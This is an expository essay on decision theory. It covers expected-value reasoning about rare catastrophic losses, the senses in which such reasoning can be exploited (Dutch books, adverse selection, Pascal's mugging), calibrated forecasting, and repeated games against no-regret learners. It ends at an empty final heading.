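# Expected-value reasoning about rare, large losses, and whether it can be exploited

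## Expected value, rare losses and the meaning of exploitation

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it doesn't know what will result. On the standard account, the agent should multiply the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, add up the results, and choose the act with the highest total. This rule becomes contentious when an outcome is very improbable and very bad, because a large enough harm can dominate the total however small its probability. An agent that follows the rule will sometimes pay to prevent harms that almost certainly would not have happened, and will sometimes accept money to take a risk that could ruin it. An opponent who knows the agent's rule might try to profit from either habit.

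In *Logic or the Art of Thinking* (1662), Arnauld and Nicole argued that fear of a harm should be proportional to its probability as well as its magnitude. They criticized people who consider only the magnitude, such as a princess who heard that a falling ceiling had crushed some people and would then enter no house without having it inspected. They estimated that lightning kills at most one person in two million, so thunder should frighten hardly anyone. Yet the same chapter advises against pursuing some very unlikely successes, however great the advantage and however little one risks. This is hard to reconcile with the rule of proportion, under which a sufficiently great advantage should make up for any improbability. Much of the later dispute about tiny probabilities is over which of these two principles to keep.

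### Credence, expected value and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, a number from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Pettigrew, in *The Dutch Book Arguments*, gives the homely example of being 20% confident that one switched off the gas before leaving. Expected value combines such credences with a measure of how good or bad the outcomes are. If P(o|A) is the probability of outcome o given that the agent performs act A, and v(o) is the value of that outcome, then

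EV(A) = Σ P(o|A) × v(o)

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 1 in 10,000 that it will lose 1,000,000 dollars this year, and is sure that its wealth will otherwise stay the same. The expected value of doing nothing is (1/10,000) × (−1,000,000) + (9,999/10,000) × 0, which is −100 dollars. If value is linear in money, so that each dollar matters as much as the last, the agent should pay up to 100 dollars to remove the risk. By the same calculation, an agent without the risk should take it on for any payment above 100 dollars.

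These are the two sides of one bet. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, describes a bet by its price C and its stake S, the amount the winner collects. A bet is fair for an agent that is equally willing to buy or sell it. The ratio C/S at which this holds is the agent's betting rate, which is usually taken to equal its credence. Here the ratio is 100/1,000,000. The buyer pays to avoid a rare loss, since the stake is paid exactly when the loss occurs, and the seller takes a fee for bearing the risk of one. At the fair price, both sides have an expected value of zero.

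Suppose an agent estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 1,000,000, so it will pay 100 to remove the risk or accept 101 to take it on. If the chance is really 1 in 100,000, the agent has overestimated the danger. Removing the risk is worth only 10, so an agent that pays 100 loses 90 in expectation to whoever sells the protection. If the chance is really 1 in 1,000, the agent has underestimated the danger. The expected loss is 1,000, so an agent that takes on the risk for 101 loses 899 in expectation to whoever unloaded it.

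A possible loss affects expected value only through its probability multiplied by its size. A 1 in 10 billion chance of losing a trillion dollars is an expected loss of $100, and so is a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of losing $10³², if a loss that large were possible.

The condition that value is linear in money does a good deal of work. Bernoulli (1954), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, the English translation of a paper of 1738, imagined a pauper holding a lottery ticket with even chances of 20,000 ducats and nothing. The pauper would do well to sell it for 9,000, and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. What one should weigh, Bernoulli concluded, is the utility of the money, meaning what it is worth to the person who gets it. Bernoulli proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what its owner already has, which makes utility a logarithm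 of wealth. Expected utility is the old sum with utilities in place of amounts:

EU(A) = Σ P(o|A) × u(o)

Bernoulli's example of a merchant named Caius shows both sides of a rare loss at once. Caius has goods in Amsterdam that would fetch 10,000 rubles in Petersburg. Of every hundred ships that make the voyage at that season, five go down, and insurance costs 800 rubles. The expected loss is only 500, so on a linear reckoning Caius should refuse. On the logarithmic one Caius should insure if the rest of his fortune is below about 5,043 rubles, and it makes sense for another man to provide the insurance if he owns more than about 14,243. Both gain from the same policy and neither has cheated the other, so a price above the expected loss is no proof of exploitation. (On Bernoulli's curve, an agent with 2,000,000 dollars would pay about 139 to remove the 1 in 10,000 risk, not 100.)

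Contemporary decision theorists mostly treat utility as a measure of preference, and the sizes of the differences between utilities matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella and a 0.6 probability of rain. If being dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, being wet 0, and being dry and unencumbered 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Decisions about rare disasters depend heavily on these differences. Nearly everyone ranks death below a broken leg, but the chance of death worth accepting to avoid a broken leg depends on how much worse death is.

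### Two arguments for maximising

One argument for maximising expected utility appeals to the long run. If an agent faces the same gamble repeatedly and the results are independent, then by the law of large numbers, the probability that its average result lies within any chosen margin of the expected value approaches 1 as the number of repetitions grows. An agent that always takes the gamble with the higher expected utility will therefore very probably end up ahead.

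The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three objections to the argument that maximizing expected utility is a good policy in the long run. First, people make many decisions only once or a few times, and never under quite the same conditions. Second, the results of successive choices often depend on each other, and so do their utilities, since a tenth prize is worth less to someone who has already won nine. Third, even a very high probability of doing well is not a certainty.

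Rare losses make the first of these objections much more serious. An agent that takes the 1 in 10,000 risk a thousand times has about a 90% chance of never suffering the loss, and after ten thousand times the chance is still about 37%. The average cost typically comes within 10% of 100 only after roughly a million repetitions. The number of repetitions needed grows in proportion as the probability shrinks, and nobody could repeat a risk of one in 10³⁰ often enough.

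Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, challenges the long-run argument for maximising expected utility with a dialogue called "Pascal's Hell". Satan offers to toss a biased coin. Heads brings humanity bliss on a cosmic scale, and tails brings everyone on Earth fifty years of excruciating pain, after which Satan returns with the same offer. At one point the probability of getting a single head in twenty million tosses is one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by a googol of zeros), but heads would create a thousand googolplex happy planets, so the expected utility of accepting is still very high. The long-run argument relies on the premise that one should adopt whatever policy is overwhelmingly likely to be best overall. In Pascal's Hell that policy is to refuse, even though accepting maximises expected utility. The argument therefore supports maximising only for agents who face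 a convenient series of gambles, and Kosonen concludes that anyone who thinks agents should always maximise needs a different argument.

The usual argument for maximising expected utility does not depend on repeating the gamble. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between risky prospects satisfy four axioms, there is some utility function for which the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. In plain words, the axioms are as follows.

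- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent finds at least one to be as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when each is mixed, with the same probability, with a third prospect Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

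The Continuity axiom bears most directly on rare harms. It requires that some chance of disaster be small enough to accept in exchange for a modest improvement on the present state of things. This can sound monstrous, but anyone who has crossed a busy road to buy a newspaper has accepted such a risk. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson defends the other three axioms with money pumps, but finds only an argument that is almost a money pump for Continuity. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves someone who violates an axiom worse off whatever happens.

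The theorem also has limits. It constructs utilities from the agent's preferences, so it cannot determine how bad a disaster is, and it takes the probabilities as given. Critics add that an agent whose preferences can be represented this way may not actually have those degrees of belief and utilities. The axioms also may not suit an agent who thinks harms can be bad without limit. Gustafsson considers only prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. Kosonen notes that the axioms in their standard form imply a bounded utility function, which limits how much any disaster can count.

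### Four things called exploitation

An agent can satisfy every axiom and still do badly against an opponent. Whether it has been exploited depends on what "exploited" means, and the word is used in at least four senses.

The plainest is a certain loss. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent taken singly, that together cost it money whatever happens. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes two lines:

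- The agent's credence in S is 0.51, so it pays $0.51 for a bet that returns $1 if S is true.
- Its credence in not-S is also 0.51, so it pays $0.51 for a bet that returns $1 if S is false.

An agent that pays $1.02 for a guaranteed dollar is certain to lose two cents. The same thing can happen with rare losses. Suppose an agent gives fire and flood a credence of 1 in 10,000 each and knows that they cannot both occur, yet gives "fire or flood" a credence of 3 in 10,000. It will pay $300 for $1,000,000 of cover against either event, and will sell $1,000,000 of cover against each one separately for $100. If a fire or flood occurs, the claim it collects covers the claim it has to pay, so it loses $100 whatever happens.

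A Dutch book exploits credences that violate the probability axioms, not the weight an agent gives to disasters. By a converse theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits to Lehman and Kemeny, if an agent's betting rates obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those rates guarantees it a loss. So pricing a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a million at 100 does not expose an agent to a Dutch book. Even an agent with incoherent credences may avoid the loss, either by declining to bet or by never meeting a clever bookmaker. Rabinowicz adds that the scheme works only on someone who decides about each bet separately, because anyone competent at arithmetic would turn the bets down if they considered them together.

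An agent may also suffer an expected loss as judged by someone with better information. Suppose Caius knows that the hull is rotten and the ship is as likely to sink as not, while the insurer knows only the general rate of five in a hundred. For 800 rubles the insurer has taken on an expected loss of 5,000. The loss is not certain, since the ship may still arrive, and the price was a good one given what the insurer knew. Being beaten in this way is not by itself a sign of irrationality, because a fully rational agent can be ignorant. As Rabinowicz puts it, "knowledge is power". *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) therefore requires that the exploiter have no information that the agent lacks. Whether calibration (the match between an agent's forecasts and the frequencies of events) protects against losses to better-informed opponents has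 some practical importance, but it is a question about what the agent knows, not about whether the agent is rational.

In other cases the loss is very probable although the expected value is positive. An agent that pays 100 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 2,000,000 gains 100 in expectation, but in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 it gets nothing for its money. Householders who insure against a fire that never happens also get nothing for their money, and few of them feel cheated. A high probability of paying for nothing therefore cannot be enough to make a bargain bad. In Pascal's Hell the loss is almost certain, so if something is wrong with that bargain, the reason must be either how probable the loss is or some other feature of the case. An agent that is paid to carry a rare loss, by contrast, will very probably come out ahead, and its good record is no evidence that it charged enough.

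The last kind of exploitation is manipulation that the agent approves of. The opponent designs an offer around the agent's decision rule, and the agent knows this but still thinks it chose rightly. The standard example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger with no evidence promises or threatens something so vast that an expected-value maximiser hands over its wallet. Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, describes the mugger as exploiting Pascal's commitment to maximising expected utility. Pascal would not describe it that way. In Kosonen's dialogue, when the coin lands tails, Pascal says "I made the right choice, given the information I had" and tells Satan to come back any time.

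The agent has made no mistake by its own standards here, so a critic has to attack those standards, by arguing that the credence is too high for so wild a claim, that no outcome can be worth so much, or that maximising expected value is the wrong rule for such cases. The mugger's victim differs from the householder in who sets the stakes. An insurer cannot make a house more valuable by saying that it is, but the mugger can name any figure. If utility has no upper limit and the agent's credence does not fall as fast as the figure rises, some figure will be large enough to make the agent pay.

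## What calibrated probabilities guarantee

The insurer of Caius's rotten ship was calibrated because it used the general rate of loss and had that rate right. Calibration gives a decision maker a guarantee, but that guarantee would not have helped the insurer.

Suppose a forecaster gives each case x a probability p(x) that some event will occur, and let y be 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. As Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, define it, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated if, for every value v among its forecasts,

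E[y | p(x) = v] = v

If forecasts are calibrated, the event occurs in a share v of the cases with a forecast of v. Real forecasters can come close to this. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) reproduces the record of the American forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, which had given 107,962 events a 10% chance. About 9% of them happened.

Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds. One forecaster may give tomorrow a 60% chance of rain and another 30%, and both may be perfectly calibrated, because each number is an average over a different group of days. Someone who announces the overall average every day is also calibrated, but their forecast doesn't distinguish tomorrow from any other day. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster with no ability to predict can still guarantee calibration in the long run by choosing forecasts partly at random, so that new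 errors tend to cancel old ones. Foster and Hart suggest "backcasting" as a better name for this.

### Acting on a calibrated forecast

An agent best-responds to a forecast when it treats the forecast as the true probability and takes the action with the highest expected value. Gopalan and Hu prove that if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, an agent that always best-responds does at least as well, on average over the cases, as it would by following any other rule that uses only the forecasts.

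To see why, sort the cases into groups with the same forecast. A rule that uses only the forecast has to treat every case in a group alike. In the group with forecast v, the event occurs in a share v of the cases, so the average payoff of an action a is

v × u(a, 1) + (1 − v) × u(a, 0)

where u(a, 1) is the payoff if the event occurs and u(a, 0) the payoff if it doesn't. This is exactly the sum that a best-responding agent maximises. Its action is therefore the best one for each group, and so for all the groups together. (A rule that picks actions at random within a group only averages the payoffs of those actions, so it can't do better.)

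Suppose an agent faces many risks of losing 1,000,000 dollars. A calibrated forecaster gives half of them a probability of 1 in 10,000 and half 1 in 1,000, and insurance costs 300 dollars per risk. The agent should insure against the likelier losses, since leaving them uninsured would cost an average of 1,000 dollars per risk, and bear the others, which cost an average of 100. This policy costs an average of 200 dollars per risk across both groups. Always insuring would cost 300, never insuring would cost 550, and insuring only against the less likely losses would cost 650.

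Conversely, if best-responding is the best rule for every decision problem, the forecasts must be perfectly calibrated. This is why calibration is useful when one person makes the forecasts and another acts on them. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old sales forecasts were not calibrated, so its buyers had learned to order more than the forecasts suggested. When the retailer switched to a more accurate, calibrated model, it lost money until the buyers stopped correcting for errors that were no longer there.

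### The cost of trusting imperfect forecasts

Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated, so an agent needs to know how much it can lose by trusting them anyway. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, compare the agent's average payoff with what it would have been if someone had first replaced each forecast with the frequency that actually went with it. Calibration decision loss, or CDL, is the largest gap of this kind over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1:

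CDL = max [average payoff with corrected forecasts − average payoff with original forecasts]

It is zero exactly when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

In Hu and Wu's example, a forecaster says 40% on half of all days and 60% on the other half, but it rains on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not loses nothing from these errors, because the corrected forecasts fall on the same sides of 50%. Now suppose someone else gets 0.7 with an umbrella in any weather, and without one gets 1 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. This person does better with an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 30%, so they take it on the 40% days and get 0.7. Without it they would have averaged 0.8 on those days. Those are half of all days, so the loss averages 0.05 a day.

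The more familiar measure, expected calibration error, is the average distance between forecast and frequency, which is 0.2 in this example. Calibration decision loss is at least the square of the expected calibration error and at most twice the error.

Hu and Wu explain that payoffs are restricted to between 0 and 1 only to fix a scale. The loss grows in proportion to the payoffs, so an agent whose best and worst payoffs differ by M can lose at most M × CDL per case by trusting the forecasts. With a CDL of 0.001, that is 10 cents when 100 dollars are at stake and a million dollars when a billion are. If an agent's possible losses have no upper limit, M is not finite, and a small CDL does not limit how much the agent can lose through miscalibration.

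### When someone else picks the cases

The theorem about best responses concerns an average over all the cases with a given forecast, so it guarantees nothing for an agent that ends up with only some of those cases.

Suppose 1,000 events are each forecast to have a 1% chance of occurring, when half have no chance and the other half have a 2% chance. About ten should occur, so the forecasts are calibrated. An agent that relies on them charges 1.2 for cover that pays 100 if a given event occurs. If it sold cover against all 1,000 events, it would collect 1,200 and expect to pay out 1,000, a gain of 0.2 per contract. But if the buyer knows which events have a 2% chance and buys cover only against those, the agent collects 600 on 500 contracts and still expects to pay out 1,000, a loss of 0.8 per contract. The agent comes out ahead only if five or fewer of the 500 events occur, which has a probability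 of about 6.5%.

Economists call this adverse selection, and it is what happened to Caius's insurer. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, write that someone who makes bets that look favourable on a calibrated forecaster's probabilities cannot lose money in the long run. That is true if the bettor takes every bet that looks favourable, or picks among them using the forecasts alone, but not if the person on the other side picks the bets and knows more. In their own analysis of a different problem, where an agent knows only a range of possible probabilities, the right decision similarly depends on what the bookie knows when making its move.

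An agent that relies on a calibrated forecast can still lose money to a buyer who has no secret source and has only heard a second calibrated forecast. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) describes two calibrated weather forecasters. One gives a 1/3 chance of rain for the first two thirds of a period and 2/3 for the last third. The other gives 2/3 for the first third and 1/3 for the rest. Together, the forecasts imply a chance of 2/3 in the first third, zero in the middle and 2/3 at the end. Suppose an agent follows the first forecaster and sells cover of 100 against rain for 40 throughout the first two thirds. It expects to gain about 7 a day. A buyer who has heard both forecasters will buy the cover only in the first third, and the agent will lose about 27 a day on average.

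The cure is to treat the offer as evidence. Before it sells, the agent should ask how likely the event is given that this buyer wants cover against it. In the example with 1,000 events, the buyer wants cover in half the cases, and all the events that occur are among them. By Bayes' rule,

P(event | buyer wants cover) = P(buyer wants cover | event) × P(event) / P(buyer wants cover) = 1 × 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02

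so the agent should charge at least 2. At that price a buyer who cares only about expected value has no reason to buy, though a buyer like Caius, with much of his fortune in one ship, may still be glad to. If the agent can't tell informed buyers from others, it has to price for the mixture. At 1.2 it breaks even when a fifth of its contracts go to informed buyers and the rest are spread evenly over both kinds of event. When half go to informed buyers, it needs 1.5.

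Multicalibration, a stronger standard from computer science, requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many specified groups as well as overall. If "cases in which this buyer wants cover" is one of the groups, the agent is safe from this kind of selection. But the agent has to know the group in advance and have enough past cases to learn the frequency within it, and an opponent may change its habits once the agent has learned them.

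Zhao and Ermon (2021), in *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions*, propose a way to protect decision makers from forecasts that are right on average but wrong in their particular case. A forecaster can rarely check the probability for a single patient or flight, because no two are the same and each gives only one result. So they have the forecaster take bets at its own odds. In their example, Alice will gain 10 dollars from a medical product if it works and lose 2 if it doesn't. The forecast is 50%, so she expects to gain 4. She agrees to pay the forecaster 6 if the product works and to receive 6 if it fails. She then gets 4 either way, even if the forecast was wrong.

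The forecaster now bears the risk. If the true chance for Alice is 10%, the forecaster loses 4.80 on the bet in expectation, and if Alice already knows that the product won't work for her, she can bet simply to collect the 6, which is another case of adverse selection. Zhao and Ermon address this with an algorithm that adjusts the forecasts and their margin of error based on past gains and losses on the bets. They prove that the forecaster's average loss per bet then shrinks to zero in the long run, even if customers try to exploit it. In a simulation using American flight records from 2015, an airline that offered such bets as insurance against delay increased both its own revenue and the combined benefit to itself and its passengers, because cautious passengers became more willing to fly.

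The proof assumes a cap on the size of the bets, and only the average loss goes to zero. A good average over many six-dollar bets won't help a forecaster pay if it then loses a six-billion-dollar bet. The scheme therefore suits frequent events with small losses, such as flight delays, much better than rare catastrophes.

### Small errors and large stakes

An agent that underestimates a risk will sell cover against it too cheaply, like the one that took on an expected loss of 1,000 for 101. If its probability is off by e and the possible loss is L, its valuation of the cover is off by e × L. The agent still makes the right choice if the price is above both its valuation and the true one, or below both. But an opponent who sets the price can gain nearly e × L in expectation.

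Whether an error in a probability is negligible depends on the stake it is multiplied by. An error of one in a million changes the expected value by a hundredth of a cent on a stake of 100 dollars, by 1,000 dollars on a stake of a billion, and by a million dollars on a stake of a trillion.

The usual measures of calibration don't account for how much a small error in probability matters when the loss is large. Gopalan and Hu want a measure that doesn't change sharply when a forecast moves from 60% to 59.999%, and note that people in machine learning typically disregard the last digits of a prediction. That is sensible when deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but for a disaster that would cost $1 billion, the same difference changes the expected loss by $10,000. Similarly, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to every 1-in-10,000 risk has an expected calibration error of only 0.0001,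 which looks excellent. Yet an agent that trusts this forecaster will sell $1 million of cover against such a risk for a cent, when the expected payout is $100.

The ratio between the true chance and the forecast is what matters for a rare loss. If the true chance is one in a thousand, a forecast of one in a million is too low by a factor of a thousand, even though the two numbers differ by less than a thousandth.

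### Checking forecasts of rare events

An agent might hope to find such errors by keeping records. Suppose it has observed n independent trials, all with the same unknown chance p of a loss, and no loss has occurred. The probability of so clean a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

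p ≈ 3/n

After a hundred years without a loss, the bound on the annual chance is still about 3%. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million trials without a loss. If FiveThirtyEight's 107,962 forecasts had all been about one kind of event that never happened, the bound would be about 1 in 36,000.

(The bound is not an estimate. A short clean record is no reason to think that the risk is high, only a poor reason to think that it is low.)

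For a possible loss of L, the corresponding bound on the expected loss is 3L/n. If the possible loss is a billion dollars, three million trials without a loss bring the bound down to 1,000 dollars. If an opponent makes the possible loss ten times larger, the agent needs ten times as many of these trials to keep the same bound. For most large disasters no such record exists, so the agent has to rely on a model of the risk, which may be wrong.

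Even forecasts of common events are hard to check, because a forecaster with many possible forecasts may use each only once. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical, perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In any finite record no two forecasts are the same, so a critic can match each one to the outcome that followed and argue that the agent should have treated it as a certain prediction of that outcome. The apparent loss never falls below 1/9, however long the record.

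They conclude that no measure of calibration can do two things at once. It cannot limit the swap regret of every agent that best-responds exactly to the forecasts, and also shrink to zero on long records from a perfectly calibrated forecaster. (Swap regret is what an agent would have gained by replacing, throughout the past, each action it took with the best fixed substitute for that action.)

One way around this is to compare the agent only with sensible alternatives. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, point out that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. They consider only rules that never reverse direction as the forecast rises, and check calibration over ranges of forecasts instead of single values. Their measure can be estimated from data, and an agent facing a yes-or-no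 decision could gain at most twice its value by switching to such a rule. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) likewise defines calibration decision loss relative to chosen classes of alternative rules, and connects the result to errors over intervals of forecasts.

Bairaktari and colleagues object that this leaves out some kinds of miscalibration, such as systematic overconfidence. They allow every alternative rule and change the agent's behaviour instead. Roughly, the agent rounds each forecast before it best-responds, so that many cases share a forecast and a record can show how often the event occurs among them. Their new measure limits the full swap regret of an agent that acts this way, and it can be estimated from data at a nearly optimal rate.

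Both approaches assume bounded payoffs, and rounding can turn a small probability into zero. In an older version of the idea, the agent rounds each forecast down to a multiple of 1/m, where m is about the cube root of the number of cases on record. With a million cases, m is about 100, so every forecast below 1% becomes zero. This makes little difference to an agent with ordinary stakes, but an agent that sells disaster insurance will charge nothing to cover disasters with forecasts below 1%.

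How people reward forecasters also affects what an agent can learn from them. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, show that measures which protect decision makers can give forecasters a reason to misreport. For example, a forecaster who is certain of rain may score better by announcing 50%. They prove that no measure can avoid this entirely if it protects decision makers and gives a good score to a forecaster who says 50% for every toss of a fair coin. If the true probabilities contain a little random noise, however, they can construct a measure that protects decision makers and gives forecasters little reason to misreport.

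Many disasters also vary in size, and an agent needs to know how bad a loss may be as well as whether there will be one. The natural forecast is then a whole probability distribution over possible losses. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, show that such forecasts can be calibrated by the usual standards and still be unreliable about extremes. They propose two checks for losses above a high threshold t:

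- Occurrence: the actual chance of a loss above t, divided by the forecast chance, should approach 1 as t rises.
- Severity: when a loss does exceed t, the amount by which it exceeds t should follow the forecast distribution.

The occurrence check uses a ratio, so a forecaster can't pass it merely because the probabilities are all close to zero. Both checks are necessary. A forecaster who gives every large loss a tenth of its true probability may still correctly describe how large such losses are when they happen. A forecaster can also be right about how often large losses happen but wrong about their size. Suppose some cases are much more dangerous than others, and a forecaster knows how common the dangerous ones are but guesses which they are. The forecast chance of a loss above any given threshold will be right on average. But the very large losses come mostly from the dangerous cases,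 which the forecaster has usually mistaken for safer ones, so these losses turn out larger than forecast.

An ordinary scoring rule, which gives each forecast a mark once the outcome is known, can't catch such mistakes. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Brehmer and Strokorb proved in 2019 that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from a forecast with the wrong tail, and Allen and colleagues show that using several rules together doesn't help. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) suggests adding a penalty for tail errors to the score when training a forecasting model. Data would still be scarce, because the higher the threshold, the fewer losses there are above it to check.

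*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that if people judge forecasters only after a catastrophe, forecasters do best by predicting catastrophe every time. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that selecting cases by their outcome makes even a calibrated forecaster seem to have underestimated the danger. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives each of 1,000 events a 1% probability, and ten of them occur. Anyone who looks only at those ten will think the forecaster's estimates were far too low and that a rival who always says 50% is much better. An agent that switches to the rival's forecasts will pay up to 50 to insure against a loss of 100, when the cover is worth 1.

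## Repeated play against an agent that acts on calibrated forecasts

An agent that plays repeatedly against the same opponent has to forecast the opponent's next move. Unlike the weather, the opponent can choose what it does partly to influence those forecasts. For example, it might behave well until the agent trusts it, and then take advantage of that trust.

*Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) models this as a repeated game between a principal and an agent. In each round the principal chooses a strategy, which may be a random mix of its actions. The agent doesn't see this strategy before acting, so it forecasts the probability of each action and chooses its best response to that forecast. The principal then sees the agent's action, and the agent sees either the principal's strategy or only the action drawn from it.

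Haghtalab and her coauthors assume only that the agent is calibrated, in a fairly weak sense. Over the rounds in which the agent chose a given action, its average forecast must come to match what the principal did on average. Their forecasting algorithm achieves this against any sequence of moves by the principal, with an error that shrinks roughly like 1/√t over any stretch of t rounds. A calibrated insurer also adjusts to adverse selection in time, because if losses are unusually common in the rounds when it sells cover, its forecasts for those rounds have to rise.

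### Stackelberg value, regret and swap regret

The table below comes from Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*. The principal picks the row and the agent picks the column. The first number in each cell is the principal's payoff and the second is the agent's. (The original has a small positive number that depends on the agent's algorithm where this version has 0.1.)

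| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value, V*, is the best payoff the principal can secure by committing to a strategy to which the agent then best-responds. Suppose the principal plays Bottom with probability q. The agent expects 0.1(1 − q) − q from Left, 2q − 1 from Middle and 0 from Right, so it prefers Left when q is below 1/11, Right when q is between 1/11 and 1/2, and Middle when q is above 1/2. The principal gets 0 if the agent plays Left, −2 if it plays Middle, and 4q − 2 if it plays Right. Since the agent plays Right only when q is at most 1/2, 4q − 2 is never above 0 in that case, and V* is 0. The principal would get 2 if it played Bottom and the agent played Right, but an agent that expects Bottom won't play Right.

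An agent's regret is the extra payoff it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. A learning algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret per round goes to zero as the game goes on, whatever the opponent does. Many standard no-regret algorithms are also mean-based, meaning they nearly always play an action that would have earned close to the highest total payoff so far if the agent had played it in every round.

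A principal can exploit such an agent by changing strategy halfway through the game. Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and, for simplicity, the agent always plays the action that would have earned the most in total so far. The principal plays Top for the first 500 rounds. The agent settles on Left and earns 50, while Middle would have earned −500 and Right 0. The principal then switches to Bottom. Left now loses 1 per round, so after 50 rounds its total is back to zero and the agent moves to Right. Middle would be the better choice, but its total is still −450 and reaches zero only as the game ends. The agent plays Right for the last 450 rounds, and the principal earns 2 in each. The principal's total is 900, or 0.9 per round, in a game with a Stackelberg value of 0. In the original version, the principal's average approaches 1 as the game gets longer.

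The agent's total payoff is 0. It would also have earned 0 by always playing Middle or always playing Right, and −450 by always playing Left, so it has no regret. But it does have swap regret, because Middle would have earned 450 in the 450 rounds when it played Right. The agent hasn't lost anything it started with, but it missed a gain because the principal could predict every one of its moves.

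The agent's past totals are a state that the principal can steer. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) notes that a profitable sequence of moves may pass through states that repeating a single strategy would never reach. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains why the trick fails against a learner without swap regret. Such a learner keeps a separate record for the rounds in which it plays each action. When it moves to Right, it starts a new record, which immediately favours Middle.

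### Why calibration limits the principal

An agent that best-responds to calibrated forecasts is protected in much the same way. It plays Right only when it forecasts a chance of Bottom between 1/11 and 1/2. If the principal plays Bottom every time, those forecasts are too low. To stay calibrated, they must rise above 1/2, so the agent switches to Middle and the principal gets −2.

Haghtalab and colleagues prove that this holds in general. We can sort the rounds by the agent's action and consider those in which it played some action b.

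1. The agent's action b was a best response to every forecast in the group. Expected payoffs are linear in probabilities, so b is also a best response to the average forecast.
2. By calibration, the average forecast is close to the principal's average strategy in those rounds.
3. The principal's average payoff in the group is therefore close to what it would get by committing to the average forecast and having the agent respond with b. By definition, that is at most V*.

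Since this is true of every group, it is true of the whole game. With high probability,

principal's average payoff ≤ V* + U × m × k × r

where U is the principal's largest possible payoff, m and k are the numbers of actions open to the principal and the agent, and r is the agent's calibration error. As r goes to zero, the limit falls to V*.

The same steps show why such an agent has no swap regret in the long run. If b is a best response to the average forecast, and that forecast is close to what the principal actually did, no other action would have done noticeably better in the rounds where the agent played b.

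Deng and colleagues had already proved the limit for any learner without swap regret, whether or not it makes forecasts. Their proof also looks at the principal's average strategy over the rounds in which the agent played b. If b is not a best response to that strategy, the agent would have gained by replacing it, and an agent whose average swap regret vanishes can make such mistakes in only a vanishing share of rounds. In the remaining rounds b is a best response, so the principal gets at most V* on average. Hartline puts the result in one line:

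principal's average payoff ≤ V* + C × (agent's average swap regret)

where C is a constant that depends on the game.

Low swap regret is sufficient for this protection and, except in special cases, also necessary. If the agent has only two actions, ordinary no-regret learning implies no swap regret. Ordinary no-regret learning is also enough in constant-sum games, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. A bet is constant-sum if both sides value money linearly.

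*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) cites an earlier result that a seller facing a bidder who uses a standard no-regret algorithm can vary the auction over time to take the full value of whatever the bidder wins, so the bidder gains nothing. The paper also proves that all no-swap-regret algorithms offer an opponent the same set of long-run outcomes.

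### What the limit leaves open

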